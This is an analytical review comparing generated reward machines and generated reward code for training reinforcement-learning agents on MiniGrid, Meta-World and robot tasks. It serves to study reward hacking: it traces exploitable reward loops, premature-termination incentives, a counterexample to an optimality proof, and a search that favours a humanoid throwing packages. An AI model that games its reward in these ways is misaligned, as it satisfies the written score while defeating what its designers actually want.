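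Finally, the model writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". An embedding function turns each instruction into a list of numbers, giving similar instructions similar numbers. The agent's policy, π(s, z), takes as input the environment state s and the embedding z of the current instruction. An agent that has learned to fetch a blue key can reuse part of that skill when a new machine requires a red one.

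After every action in training, the agent receives

total reward = environment's reward + machine's reward.

Suppose an agent in DoorKey picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again, opens the door and reaches the goal. The reward machine gives 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.5, and the environment adds nearly 1 if the agent was quick. The machine's reward is denser than the environment's but much sparser than code that gives a reward at every step.

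### What the agents learned

Castanyer and colleagues trained their MiniGrid agents with DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. On DoorKey, they used grids of increasing size, with either a fixed layout or a new one in every episode. They compared an agent with a reward machine against plain DQN, DQN plus a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. The agent with the reward machine earned more than the others on every grid, and its learning curves flattened after about 300,000 steps. In a separate test, agents made no progress when the image model CLIP rewarded them according to how well each frame matched a description of the goal.

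The three harder tasks were KeyCorridor, BlockedUnlockPickup and UnlockToUnlock. In BlockedUnlockPickup, a ball blocks the locked door and the target is a box behind the door. In UnlockToUnlock, the key to the second door is behind the first. The agent with the reward machine earned nearly perfect rewards on all three, while the baselines learned nothing. Each result is averaged over three random seeds.

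These comparisons show that extra rewards for the key and the door help an agent reach a distant goal. None of the baselines rewards the key or the door directly, so the comparisons don't show whether the automaton format itself helps. Testing that would require a baseline in which a few lines of Python give the same bonuses for the same events.

For UnlockToUnlock, Castanyer and colleagues plot the machine's reward and the task success rate over training. The machine's reward rises first, and success rises sharply once the agent reliably completes the stages. If the agent had been gaming the machine, the machine's reward would have risen while success stayed low. Halfway through training, though, the same agent could have triggered the reward-hacking warning that Wang and colleagues used. The machine gives 0.1 for each key and 0.2 for each door, so an agent that opens both doors and then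 fails has earned 0.6, which is above the warning's threshold of 0.5.

The method also worked outside MiniGrid, in Craftium, a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft. The agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond. PPO agents with a generated reward machine consistently completed the sequence, while PPO alone made little progress. The machine has no loops, and nobody had to correct it.

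The printed version of the Craftium machine nevertheless contains an error. It lists the rewards for stone, iron and diamond under the transition from the first state to the second, but the transitions for these events start from later states. A program that followed the text literally would therefore reward only wood. The agents' success suggests that the training software differed from the printed version. A program could find this error by checking that every reward belongs to an existing transition.

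Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a puck on a shelf. Castanyer and colleagues trained agents on five of these tasks with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm suited to continuous movements. On most of the five, agents with a reward machine succeeded more often than agents with only a sparse reward. Meta-World comes with dense reward code written by people, but the researchers replaced it with the sparse reward and report no comparison between reward machines and the hand-written code.

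A further experiment tested the machine's rewards and embeddings separately by training one agent on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, which generates many small puzzles with different rules. With the rewards but no embeddings, the agent learned several tasks but struggled because it had no information about which subgoal was active. With embeddings but no machine rewards, performance fell quickly as tasks were added. Only the combination still performed well on ten tasks. Some of ARM-FM's advantage therefore comes from giving the agent information about which stage it has reached, which is unrelated to whether the reward can be gamed.

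### What people had to repair

Castanyer and colleagues list where a person intervened. Nobody edited any of the 1,000 reward machines generated for XLand-MiniGrid. Their record for the other tasks is below.

| Task | Problem with the first machine | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | none found | none |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | none reported | none |
| UnlockPickup | no transition for a dropped key | a person asked for one |
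| KeyCorridor | too few rewards | a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering rooms |
| Craftium | none reported | none |
| Meta-World, all tasks | agents got stuck, for example by grasping the object without moving it | a person rescaled some rewards |

Of these repairs, only the Meta-World one involves a trained agent doing something unwanted. The agents earned the reward for grasping the object but then failed to carry it to its destination. Castanyer and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning the agents had settled on a behaviour that small changes don't improve, although a better one exists.

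Whether holding the object was also gaming depends on the original reward values. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, holding would have to earn more than some policy that is truly better. The machine rewards a grasp only once, and an agent has to grasp the object before delivering it, so an agent that could deliver reliably would earn more by doing so. An agent that is still learning may earn more by holding still. In the printed machine, bringing the object near its destination earns 0.8 and dropping it loses 0.4. If the agent can't pick the object up again, and ignoring discounting and the later reward for success, attempting delivery earns more than holding still only when more than a third of attempts succeed. The paper prints only one set of values, so the incentive before the repair is unknown.

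The person who fixed the Meta-World reward machines changed the reward values but not the events. The automaton's stages and their order were suitable, but its original rewards led agents to the wrong behaviour. The problem showed up in the behaviour of trained agents, which is also where researchers find problems in ordinary reward code.

The KeyCorridor repair addressed a failure to learn rather than gaming, since an agent that rarely receives a reward has little to exploit. The revised machine gives 0.1 for standing in a purple doorway without the key, 0.2 for getting the key, 0.25 for standing in the purple doorway with it, and 0.5 for opening a red door. These colours tie the machine to layouts with purple and red doors. More importantly, the task is to pick up the object behind the red door, but the machine's last reward is for opening the door, and it has no event for picking up the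 object.

UnlockToUnlock's machine can also finish too early. It reaches its final state either when the agent enters the last room, for a reward of 0.3, or when the agent picks up a ball, for a reward of 1. An agent will normally enter the room before it can reach the ball, so it receives 0.3 and can no longer earn the larger reward.

The printed machines make it possible to calculate how much an agent could earn without ever finishing the task.

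| Machine | Most reward without finishing | Further reward for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.5 | 1.0 and the environment's reward |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.6 | 1.0 and the environment's reward |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0.9 | usually the environment's reward only |
| KeyCorridor | 1.05 | the environment's reward only |

In the first two machines, finishing clearly earns more reward than stopping early. In the other two, the agent has a reason to finish only because the system adds the environment's own reward. Without it, an agent trained on the KeyCorridor machine would gain nothing by picking up the object. The environment's reward matches the true objective exactly, and designers of real tasks seldom have such a reward.

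### The dropped key

In UnlockPickup, the agent needs a key to open a door and then picks up a box. The first reward machine had no transition for the agent dropping the key. After a person pointed this out, the generator added a transition for the lost progress, and agents then solved the task. Castanyer and colleagues report the missing transition but no agent that exploited it, so the failure described next is hypothetical.

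In the part of the machine that tracks the key, the agent has no key in state u₀ and has one in u₁, and moving from u₀ to u₁ earns 0.1. The designer can treat a dropped key in three ways: leave the transition out, send the machine back to u₀ with no penalty, or send it back with a reward of −0.1. The table shows what an agent earns under each design if it repeatedly picks up and drops the key.

| Step | No transition for dropping | Back to u₀, reward 0 | Back to u₀, reward −0.1 |
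|---|---|---|---|
| picks up key | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| drops key | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| picks up key | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| drops key | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| picks up key | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **0.1** | **0.3** | **0.1** |

If the machine has no transition for losing the key, it stays in u₁ after the agent drops the key. Picking the key up again then earns nothing, so there is no positive reward cycle. But the machine's state no longer matches the world, because the agent has no key and its instruction is still to open the door. The KeyCorridor machine has this fault. An agent can't gain reward from the mismatch, though it may learn more slowly.

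The loophole appears when the machine returns to u₀ without a penalty. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Castanyer and colleagues used for DQN, picking up and dropping the key for ever is worth

0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 5.0.

If finishing the task earns 1 from the reward machine and at most 1 from the environment, the agent gets more reward by playing with the key.

A penalty of −0.1 closes the loophole, since the rewards in each loop now add up to zero before discounting. Discounting makes each penalty slightly smaller than the reward before it, but the agent still gains nothing by dropping the key. Looping forever is worth 0.1 / (1 + γ), or about 0.05, while picking up the key once and keeping it is worth 0.1.

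Castanyer and colleagues give these values, +0.1 and −0.1, when they discuss UnlockPickup. They don't print the reward machine for that task, but the one for UnlockToUnlock uses the same pair for both of its keys. The DoorKey machine uses +0.2 and −0.2. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent gets +0.2 for picking up the key and −0.3 for losing it, so picking it up and dropping it gives a net loss of 0.1.

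A small mistake in repairing the harmless omission could have created the loophole. ARM-FM's text format lists transitions and rewards separately, so a model that added the lost-key transition but omitted its reward would produce the second design. The critic might not catch this mistake, because its checklist calls for "penalties or zero-rewards" when the agent loses progress, although it also calls for reward sizes that rule out reward hacking.

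Python code can implement the same three designs. A flag that records the first pickup and never resets gives the first design. Resetting the flag when the agent drops the key creates the loophole, and also subtracting 0.1 at that point closes it. Wang and colleagues told their model to use one-time bonuses, which produce the first design.

### A reward loop in the printed robot machine

The Meta-World machine, as printed, contains a positive reward cycle. Its first three states are "far from the object" (u₀), "near the object" (u₁) and "holding the object" (u₂).

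| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| u₀ to u₁: the gripper comes near the object | 0.20 |
| u₁ to u₂: the gripper grasps it | 0.40 |
| u₂ to u₀: the gripper lets go | −0.40 |
| **One full loop** | **0.20** |

When the gripper lets go, the machine returns to u₀ even though the gripper is still next to the object. At the next step it detects "near the object" and gives another 0.20. The penalty for letting go cancels the reward for the grasp but not the reward for coming near, so this machine has a positive reward cycle. Castanyer and colleagues state that none of their machines has one, and their argument that the optimal policy is preserved depends on this.

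The faster an agent can release and grasp the object, the more reward it gets from the loop. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth about 1.7 if each round takes ten steps and about 3.7 if it takes five. From u₂, finishing the task yields at most 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 from the machine, plus the environment's reward. An agent that needs ten steps per round therefore does better by finishing, but one that needs only five might not. Castanyer and colleagues don't report any agent that used the loop. They briefly describe agents that grasped the object without moving it, which could mean that the agents held it still or grasped it repeatedly.

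This happens because moving from u₀ to u₂ earns a total of 0.60 through u₁ but only 0.40 directly. Raising the direct reward to 0.60 and the penalty for letting go to −0.60 would make the rewards around every loop among these states add up to zero.

The machine's explicit structure makes the loop easier to find than an equivalent fault in a long Python function with several counters would be. A reader can trace the loop on paper, and a program could add up the rewards around every cycle. But the machine was still published with the fault, although a person had adjusted reward values for the Meta-World tasks by hand.

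### Code and automata side by side

Neither study trained agents on the other's reward format. Castanyer and colleagues listed Eureka, which searches for good reward code, in a table of features but did not train agents on its rewards. Generated code and generated automata can therefore be compared on key-and-door tasks only across the two papers, which differ in much more than reward format.

| | Wang and colleagues | Castanyer and colleagues |
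|---|---|---|
| Reward | Python function | automaton with Python event detectors |
| Language model | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main runs | a generator and a critic |
| Advice in the prompts | one-time bonuses, no continuous rewards | no raw actions, few states, no reward hacking |
| Feedback | results of short training runs | comments from the critic or a person |
| Human repair of the reward | none | UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor |
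| Density | from one-time bonuses to a reward at every step | a few rewards per episode |
| Agent's input | observation | observation and embedding of the machine state |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | DQN |
| Training | 3,000 episodes, plus up to 1,500 in probes | up to 10 million steps |
| Random seeds | 10, each with its own reward function | 3 |
| KeyCorridor layout | S3R1, the smallest | S3R3, which is larger |

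The contrast is largest on BlockedUnlockPickup. Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded in 0.7% of episodes with one-shot Python rewards and 0.6% with refined ones, while Castanyer and colleagues' agents, trained with a reward machine, earned nearly perfect rewards. But hand-written Python rewards reached only 0.8% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the language model's code doesn't explain the low score. Wang and colleagues concluded that reward shaping alone couldn't solve the task. Yet Castanyer and colleagues' reward machine gives 0.2 each for the ball, the key and the door, which is a form of shaping. The algorithm, the amount of training or the stage information could explain the difference in results.

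The training budgets differ at least fivefold. Each DoorKey-8×8 episode is limited to 640 steps, so 3,000 episodes contain at most 1.92 million steps, whereas Castanyer and colleagues allowed 10 million. The extra training probably matters little on DoorKey, where their agents stopped improving after about 300,000 steps, but it could matter a great deal on the harder tasks.

On DoorKey, the two formats produced similar rewards. The reward machine gives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for opening the door. The first Python function that Wang and colleagues print gives 0.2 and 0.25 for the same events, and the last version raises the door bonus to 0.3. The first version's main fault is its bonus for holding the key, which can be deleted without using an automaton. A Python function with the machine's exact rewards, including the penalty for dropping the key, would train an agent identically if the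 agent also received the same information about its stage of the task.

The two studies also sample rewards differently. Wang and colleagues used a separately generated function for each seed, so their results reflect how much the model's output varies. Castanyer and colleagues print one finished machine each for DoorKey, BlockedUnlockPickup, UnlockToUnlock and KeyCorridor, after several rounds of criticism and, for KeyCorridor, advice from a person. Three training runs with one such machine show how reliably an agent learns from it, but they show little about how often a language model would write a bad one.

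Even under matched conditions, success rates would not measure how often agents game their rewards. The plain DQN agent failed on all three harder tasks, but it had nothing to game, because it received only the reward that the environment gives for finishing the task. An agent with extra rewards can also fail without gaming them, as in Wang and colleagues' cases of misunderstanding and weak shaping.

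A high success rate is more informative than a low one because it limits how often the agent can have gamed the reward. If an agent finishes 99% of episodes, it can have collected reward without finishing in at most 1%. With a success rate of 0.7%, it could have done so in anywhere from none to 99.3% of episodes. To narrow that range, researchers would have to record the agent's reward and behaviour in the failed episodes and check whether it was collecting rewards or was lost.

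## What a proof about reward machines guarantees

Besides running experiments on their reward machines, Castanyer and colleagues argue mathematically in an appendix that rewards for keys, doors and other milestones don't change which policy is best if the automaton meets two conditions. A valid proof would cover every agent and environment, including those that nobody has tested. The conditions exclude some common exploits, but they don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

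### The claim and the proof sketch

The original sparse task gives its only reward at a goal state, which ends the episode. The reward machine gives further rewards along the way. Proposition 1 makes two assumptions about the machine:

1. It has no positive reward cycle. On any path from a machine state back to itself, the rewards add up to zero or less.
2. The final reward, for entering an accepting state, is greater than the total reward of any trajectory that has not reached one.

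Castanyer and colleagues conclude that a policy that is optimal for the reward machine is also optimal for the original sparse task. In their proof sketch, they start from the fact that the machine has no positive cycles, which limits what an agent can earn by looping. They then argue that the best policy always reaches an accepting state, because the final reward is larger than anything the agent can earn without finishing. The intermediate rewards therefore guide exploration without changing the set of optimal policies.

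The cycle condition rules out exploits such as repeatedly picking up and dropping a key for reward. The final-reward condition rules out collecting the bonuses and then stopping, at least if the agent can reach the goal with certainty, delay doesn't reduce the return and the machine has no penalties. But with a discount factor below 1, an agent must also reach the goal quickly to be optimal in the original task, and the proof sketch doesn't cover speed.

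### A profitable detour

The following counterexample is not from the paper. An agent can go straight to the goal and arrive at step 10, or take a detour that passes an optional bonus at step 5 and arrives at step 15. The goal is worth 1, the bonus is worth 0.1, and γ = 0.99. Both conditions hold, because the machine gives the bonus only once and so has no positive cycle, and the final reward of 1 is greater than 0.1.

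| Route | Discounted bonus | Discounted goal reward | Machine's total | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 0 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| detour | 0.095 | 0.860 | 0.955 | 0.860 |

The best policy for the machine takes the detour, but the best policy for the original task goes straight to the goal, so Proposition 1 is false as stated. Any bonus above about 0.047 makes the detour score higher than the direct route under the machine. The detour still scores higher, 1.815 to 1.809, when a second reward of 1 is added at the goal to represent the environment's own reward.

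The harm here is only a delay of five steps, but it can be much worse when success is uncertain. Suppose a robot has enough battery for one trip. On a flat road, it is certain to collect bonuses worth 0.9 in total, but the road doesn't lead to the goal. On a steep road, it reaches the goal half the time and otherwise gets stuck with nothing. Ignoring discounting, the steep road is worth 0.5 both in the original task and to an agent trained on the machine. The flat road is worth 0 in the original task but 0.9 to that agent. The best policy for the machine therefore never tries to reach the goal, even though the final reward of 1 is greater than 0.9 and there are no cycles.

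A larger final reward would help, but the size needed depends on the environment. The goal must be worth more than 1.8 if the chance of success is 50%, and more than 90 if it is 1%. Discounting has a similar effect, since with γ = 0.99 a guaranteed reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth only 0.37. A designer can't learn the chance of success or the number of steps to the goal by reading the automaton.

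Penalties can also break the claim, even without chance or discounting, because the conditions limit how much an agent can gain before the end but not how much it can lose. If the only path to the goal triggers a penalty of 2, finishing earns 1 − 2 = −1, while doing nothing earns 0.

### Which printed machines meet the conditions

Castanyer and colleagues state that the proposition holds for all the machines in their paper. The reasons they give for UnlockPickup, DoorKey and Craftium address cycles but not the size of the final reward. The table shows whether the printed machines meet each condition, based only on the machine's rewards and on the assumption that Craftium's misprinted rewards belong to the intended transitions.

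| Machine | Most profitable loop | Most reward before the last transition | Reward for the last transition | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | yes |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1.0 | no |
| KeyCorridor | no loop | 0.55 | 0.5 | no |
| Craftium | no loop | 1.5 | 1.25 | no |
| Meta-World | +0.20 | no limit, because of the loop | 1.5 | no |

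A machine that fails the final-reward condition isn't necessarily exploitable. In Craftium, the agent can't get the diamond without the earlier materials, so the rewards for them don't compete with the final one. An agent that has already earned 1.5 still gains another 1.25 by finishing. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary for Craftium, though it is too weak for the robot with one battery charge.

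The KeyCorridor machine includes an optional bonus like the one in the detour example. Once the agent has the key, it can open the red door immediately or first collect 0.25 in the purple doorway. If the key is behind the purple door, the agent passes through that doorway anyway. In a layout with another way out, the bonus would be worth a ten-step detour.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, fixes the detour example. If the potential is 0 before the bonus, 0.101 after it, and 0 at the goal, the agent still receives 0.1 when it reaches the bonus, but then loses slightly more than that over the rest of the episode.

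| Part of the detour | Shaping per step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| step 5, reaching the bonus | +0.1 | +0.0951 |
| steps 6 to 14 | −0.00101 | −0.0082 |
| step 15, reaching the goal | −0.101 | −0.0869 |
| **Sum** | | **0** |

The detour is now worth 0.860 and the direct route 0.904, the same as in the original task. The bonuses also cancel when outcomes are uncertain. If the episode ends on the flat road, where the final potential is also zero, the robot gives back all of its bonuses.

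*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this method and traced several well-known faults in shaping to other kinds of bonuses. It also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If a shaping reward cannot be written in this form, then for some transition probabilities and some reward, no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. The detour refutes Proposition 1. The converse does not, because the proposition covers only sparse tasks with a large final reward.

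Castanyer and colleagues call their +0.1 for picking up a key and −0.1 for losing it "potential-based". But the machine never subtracts the 0.1 if the agent keeps the key and finishes, so an optional bonus can still change the agent's route.

The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), it applies to tasks that never end or that end in an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. If a time limit cuts off an episode and the code doesn't subtract the remaining potential, the agent keeps its bonus. The paper also describes a different approach by Behboudian and colleagues, who gradually reduce the shaping rewards to zero during training so that they don't affect the final policy.

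### Computing the shaping from the automaton

A designer doesn't have to choose the potential by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who use the negative of each machine state's value, find those values with a standard method called value iteration. The algorithm gives every machine state a value of 0. It then repeatedly updates each non-terminal state u to

v(u) = the largest value of (reward + γ × value of the next machine state)

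over all combinations of events, and stops when the values no longer change. The calculation treats every event as available at every step, so it ignores how far away the key is or how often an attempt fails. It works only for simple reward machines.

For DoorKey, the designer would first remove the rewards for the key and the door, leaving only a reward of 1 for the goal. With γ = 0.99, the state values are 0.980 without the key, 0.99 with it, 1 once the door is open and 0 at the end. The table compares the resulting rewards with the printed ones and with those from a potential chosen to resemble the printed rewards. That potential is 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0 for the same four states.

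| Move | Printed machine | Chosen potential | Computed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait without the key | 0 | 0 | 0.0098 |
| pick up the key | 0.2 | 0.198 | 0 |
| wait with the key | 0 | −0.002 | 0.0099 |
| lose the key | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0197 |
| open the door | 0.3 | 0.295 | 0 |
| wait with the door open | 0 | −0.005 | 0.01 |
| reach the goal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The chosen potential gives almost the same rewards as the printed machine until the last step, where it subtracts the 0.5 that the agent earned for the key and the door. A language model that generates reward machines could therefore write potentials instead of rewards, and software could calculate the rewards from them. The agent would get nearly the same guidance, and the rewards would have a guarantee that the printed machine lacks.

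The computed potential gives a small reward for losing the key, but picking up the key and losing it again earns exactly as much, after discounting, as waiting for two steps. The rewards for waiting rise only from 0.0098 to 0.01 as the agent makes progress. They may be too similar to guide a learning agent well, so the agent may not find the best policy even though the potential preserves it.

The algorithm preserves the best policy for whatever machine it receives. If the machine in the detour example kept its 0.1 bonus, the shaped reward would still favour the detour.

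*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extends the calculation to cases where the detector's output leaves it uncertain which events have occurred. The agent then has a probability for each machine state, and the potential is the average of the states' potentials weighted by those probabilities. In the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 without coffee and −1 with it. If the probability of having coffee rises from 0 to 0.5, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−0.95) + 0.9 = 0.045.

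### Why unhackable rewards are rare

Proposition 1 concerns only the best policies, whereas Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards covers every pair of policies. They call two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other, and unhackable otherwise. The detour machine and the original task are hackable, because switching from the direct route to the detour raises the machine's return from 0.904 to 0.955 and lowers the original task's from 0.904 to 0.860.

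Their main theorem applies when the set of possible policies contains an open set, meaning that some policy stays in the set after any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. Under the theorem, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the set in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

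The theorem is so strict because a policy's return is linear in its visit counts. Let F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is a direction in that space, with the return depending on how far the point lies along it. If two rewards point in different directions, a small change to the policy can raise the return under one and lower it under the other.

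For example, let y be the expected discounted number of times the agent reaches the goal, and let x be the expected discounted number of times it collects an optional bonus worth 0.1. The true return is y, and the written return is y + 0.1x. A policy change that increases x by 0.1 and decreases y by 0.005 raises the written return by 0.005 and lowers the true return by the same amount. If the bonus were 0.001, the same increase in x would still raise the written return when y fell by 0.00005. Shrinking the bonus therefore reduces the conflict but can't remove it.

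Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the shaped and unshaped rewards are unhackable.

### Restricting the policies

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies under two natural restrictions for a designer who might care only about policies that training is likely to produce. The first restriction keeps policies whose return is within some margin of the best, and the second keeps policies that are almost deterministic, choosing one action with high probability in every state. The theorem applies because both restricted sets still contain open sets, however small the margin.

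For any reward on a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a different, non-constant reward that is unhackable with respect to it. The deterministic policies of a finite environment, which always take the same action in the same state, form such a set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor error in this theorem, which also needs the assumption that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. If they do, every non-constant reward ranks the policies in one direction along the line or the other, so two such rewards either rank them identically or are hackable.

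This result guarantees that some safe alternative exists, but not that the designer has written it. The direct route and the detour are both deterministic, so excluding stochastic policies wouldn't make the detour machine safe. Safe alternatives may also differ very little from the true reward. In an example by Skalse and colleagues with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. For each of these 12, a simpler reward can treat exactly one pair of policies as equal, but treating three as equal makes all four equal.

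### Applying the theorem to a reward machine

The theorem is about ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. A reward machine's reward also depends on the machine state, but Toro Icarte and colleagues turn it into an ordinary reward by treating each pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state as a single state in a new decision process. The reward there depends only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state, and every policy keeps the same expected return.

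If the environment and the automaton are both finite, so is the set of pairs. An environment with 100 states and a machine with two non-terminal states give 200 pairs before the episode ends. The original sparse reward can also be written on these pairs because it ignores u. The theorem therefore applies to the reachable pairs. The machine's reward must rank all policies as the true reward does, be constant, or be hackable, so an automaton has no advantage over Python code in this respect.

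The true objective might depend on something that neither s nor u records, such as how long the coffee has been cooling. Adding this information to the state makes the theorem apply again, as long as the number of states stays finite. Skalse and colleagues did not study infinite environments or rewards that depend on history in other ways.

An agent won't necessarily game a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, partly because it treats the true and proxy rewards alike. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses in true reward or account for how likely training is to reach each policy.

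*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only written rewards that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy in the detour example reaches the goal in 20 steps, for a return of 0.818. The detour earns 0.860 in the original task, so it does not count as hacking. The robot on the flat road earns 0 in the original task, which is worse than any reference policy that sometimes reaches the goal. That robot's reward machine is therefore hackable even under the less strict definition, if the correlation requirement is met.

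### The written task and the true objective

Even a correct version of Proposition 1 would connect the reward machine only to the sparse task as written. That is enough in MiniGrid, where the designer only wants the agent to reach the goal. But suppose the task is to deliver coffee. The agent can run to the office in 10 steps and spill half the cup, or walk there in 15 steps and spill nothing. The sparse task gives a reward of 1 for any delivery, even though the designer values half a cup half as much as a full one.

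| Policy | Sparse task | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| run and spill half | 0.904 | 0.452 |
| walk and spill nothing | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The agent prefers to run, with or without potential-based shaping. To change that, the designer has to add an event for spilled coffee or change the reward in some other way.

Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable if it stands in for everything people care about. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the possible policies or how strongly the agent optimizes, or using methods that don't optimize a reward. For rewards learned from data, they also recommend testing the trained policy in a controlled setting before deployment.

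## Evolutionary search over reward code for robots

For robots, the written task is usually a score that the simulator computes, such as running speed or the share of packages delivered. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses such scores to search for reward code. A language model writes many reward programs, a simulated robot trains on each, and the program that produced the best-scoring robot becomes the starting point for the next round. Anything the score doesn't measure therefore has no influence on which program is chosen.

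### How the search works

Eureka starts with a task description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The source code lists the variables that a reward program can use. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The language model, originally GPT-4, writes 16 reward programs.
2. A separate policy trains on each program with PPO.
3. The simulator gives each trained policy a task score, and the program with the highest score survives.
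4. Software summarizes the training run in text, and the model uses this summary to revise the surviving program.

For each task, Ma and colleagues made five runs of five rounds each, for a total of 400 reward programs. The summary, which they call reward reflection, lists the task score and the value of every reward component at several points in training. If a penalty stays near zero throughout, for example, the model can raise its weight. When the model received only the task score, average results on one of the two benchmarks fell by 28.6%. The summary contains only numbers, so the model can't directly observe how the robot moves.

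### The 2023 result and later reruns

In 2023, Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. They reported that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks from IsaacGym, a robot simulator, and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. That is 24 of 29, so the 83% seems to include ties. They measured success with the same task score that selected the rewards, so a policy that reached a high score through unwanted behaviour would have counted as a success.

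Three groups with competing methods have since rerun Eureka as a baseline: Yang, Zhou and colleagues in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues in *RF-Agent* (2026), and Lee, Subramanian and colleagues in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The IsaacGym results are normalized so that training directly on the task score gives 0 and training on the expert's reward gives 1. The other results are success rates.

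| Rerun | Language model | Tasks | Expert reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | IsaacGym (9) | 1 | 1.61 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | two robot hands (20) | 45.9% | 46.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | ManiSkill2, mostly robot arms (6) | 43.4% | 44.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | IsaacGym (7) | 1 | 0.63 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | IsaacGym (7) | 1 | 2.00 |
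| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5 | ManiSkill, tabletop (12) | 74% | 87% |

Eureka's advantage over experts depends on the language model and the tasks, and it almost disappears on two of the benchmarks. The average of 2.00 also depends heavily on one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The expert's reward scores only 0.11 there and the sparse baseline scores 0.04, so Eureka's 0.52 becomes a normalized score of 6.9. Without that task, the average is about 1.2. Eureka also scores below the expert on two of the four locomotion tasks.

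Yang and colleagues also found that performance fell during the search on 23% of IsaacGym tasks. In three quarters of those cases, the model had changed only the weights of the reward components. On one task, it kept switching among the same few sets of weights. An automaton's rewards also need suitable sizes, and a person had to rescale them in ARM-FM's machines for Meta-World. All three groups were promoting their own methods, so they had less reason to get the best results from Eureka.

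### How selection can favour bad behaviour

If an agent collects a generated reward without doing the task, as in reward flooding, it gets a low task score and the search discards that reward function. This filter fails when the task score leaves out something the designer wants.

Suppose the designer wants packages delivered undamaged, but the task score counts all deliveries. The search compares three invented candidates:

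| Reward mainly for | Learned behaviour | Delivered (task score) | Share of deliveries damaged | Delivered undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| being close to the package | stands beside it | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| moving it with both hands on it | pushes it | 85% | 2% | 83% |
| the package's speed towards the target | throws it | 95% | 60% | 38% |

The search correctly rejects the first candidate, whose agent games its reward by standing still. It then chooses the third, which does the most damage, and the model improves a reward for throwing in the next round.

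A larger search makes this mistake more likely. If 5% of generated rewards lead to throwing, and throwing always scores highest, the chance that the search selects a reward that leads to throwing is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n independent candidates. That is 5% for one candidate, 56% for 16 and 98% for 80.

A search over automata would have the same problem if it used the same score. An automaton with the events "package reached" and "package at target" would accept a throw, and it would score higher than one that also required the robot to keep its hands on the package.

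Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the task score may not fully match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments on a simulated humanoid's running style. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting robot with videos of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. A search that selected for speed alone would have rejected the gait most people preferred.

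### A package thrown, and a package pushed with the torso

The thrown package is based on a real case. Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Trained with a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package. The instruction ruled this out, but the task's success test doesn't check how the package arrives. The language model couldn't tell from Eureka's numerical summary that anything was wrong.

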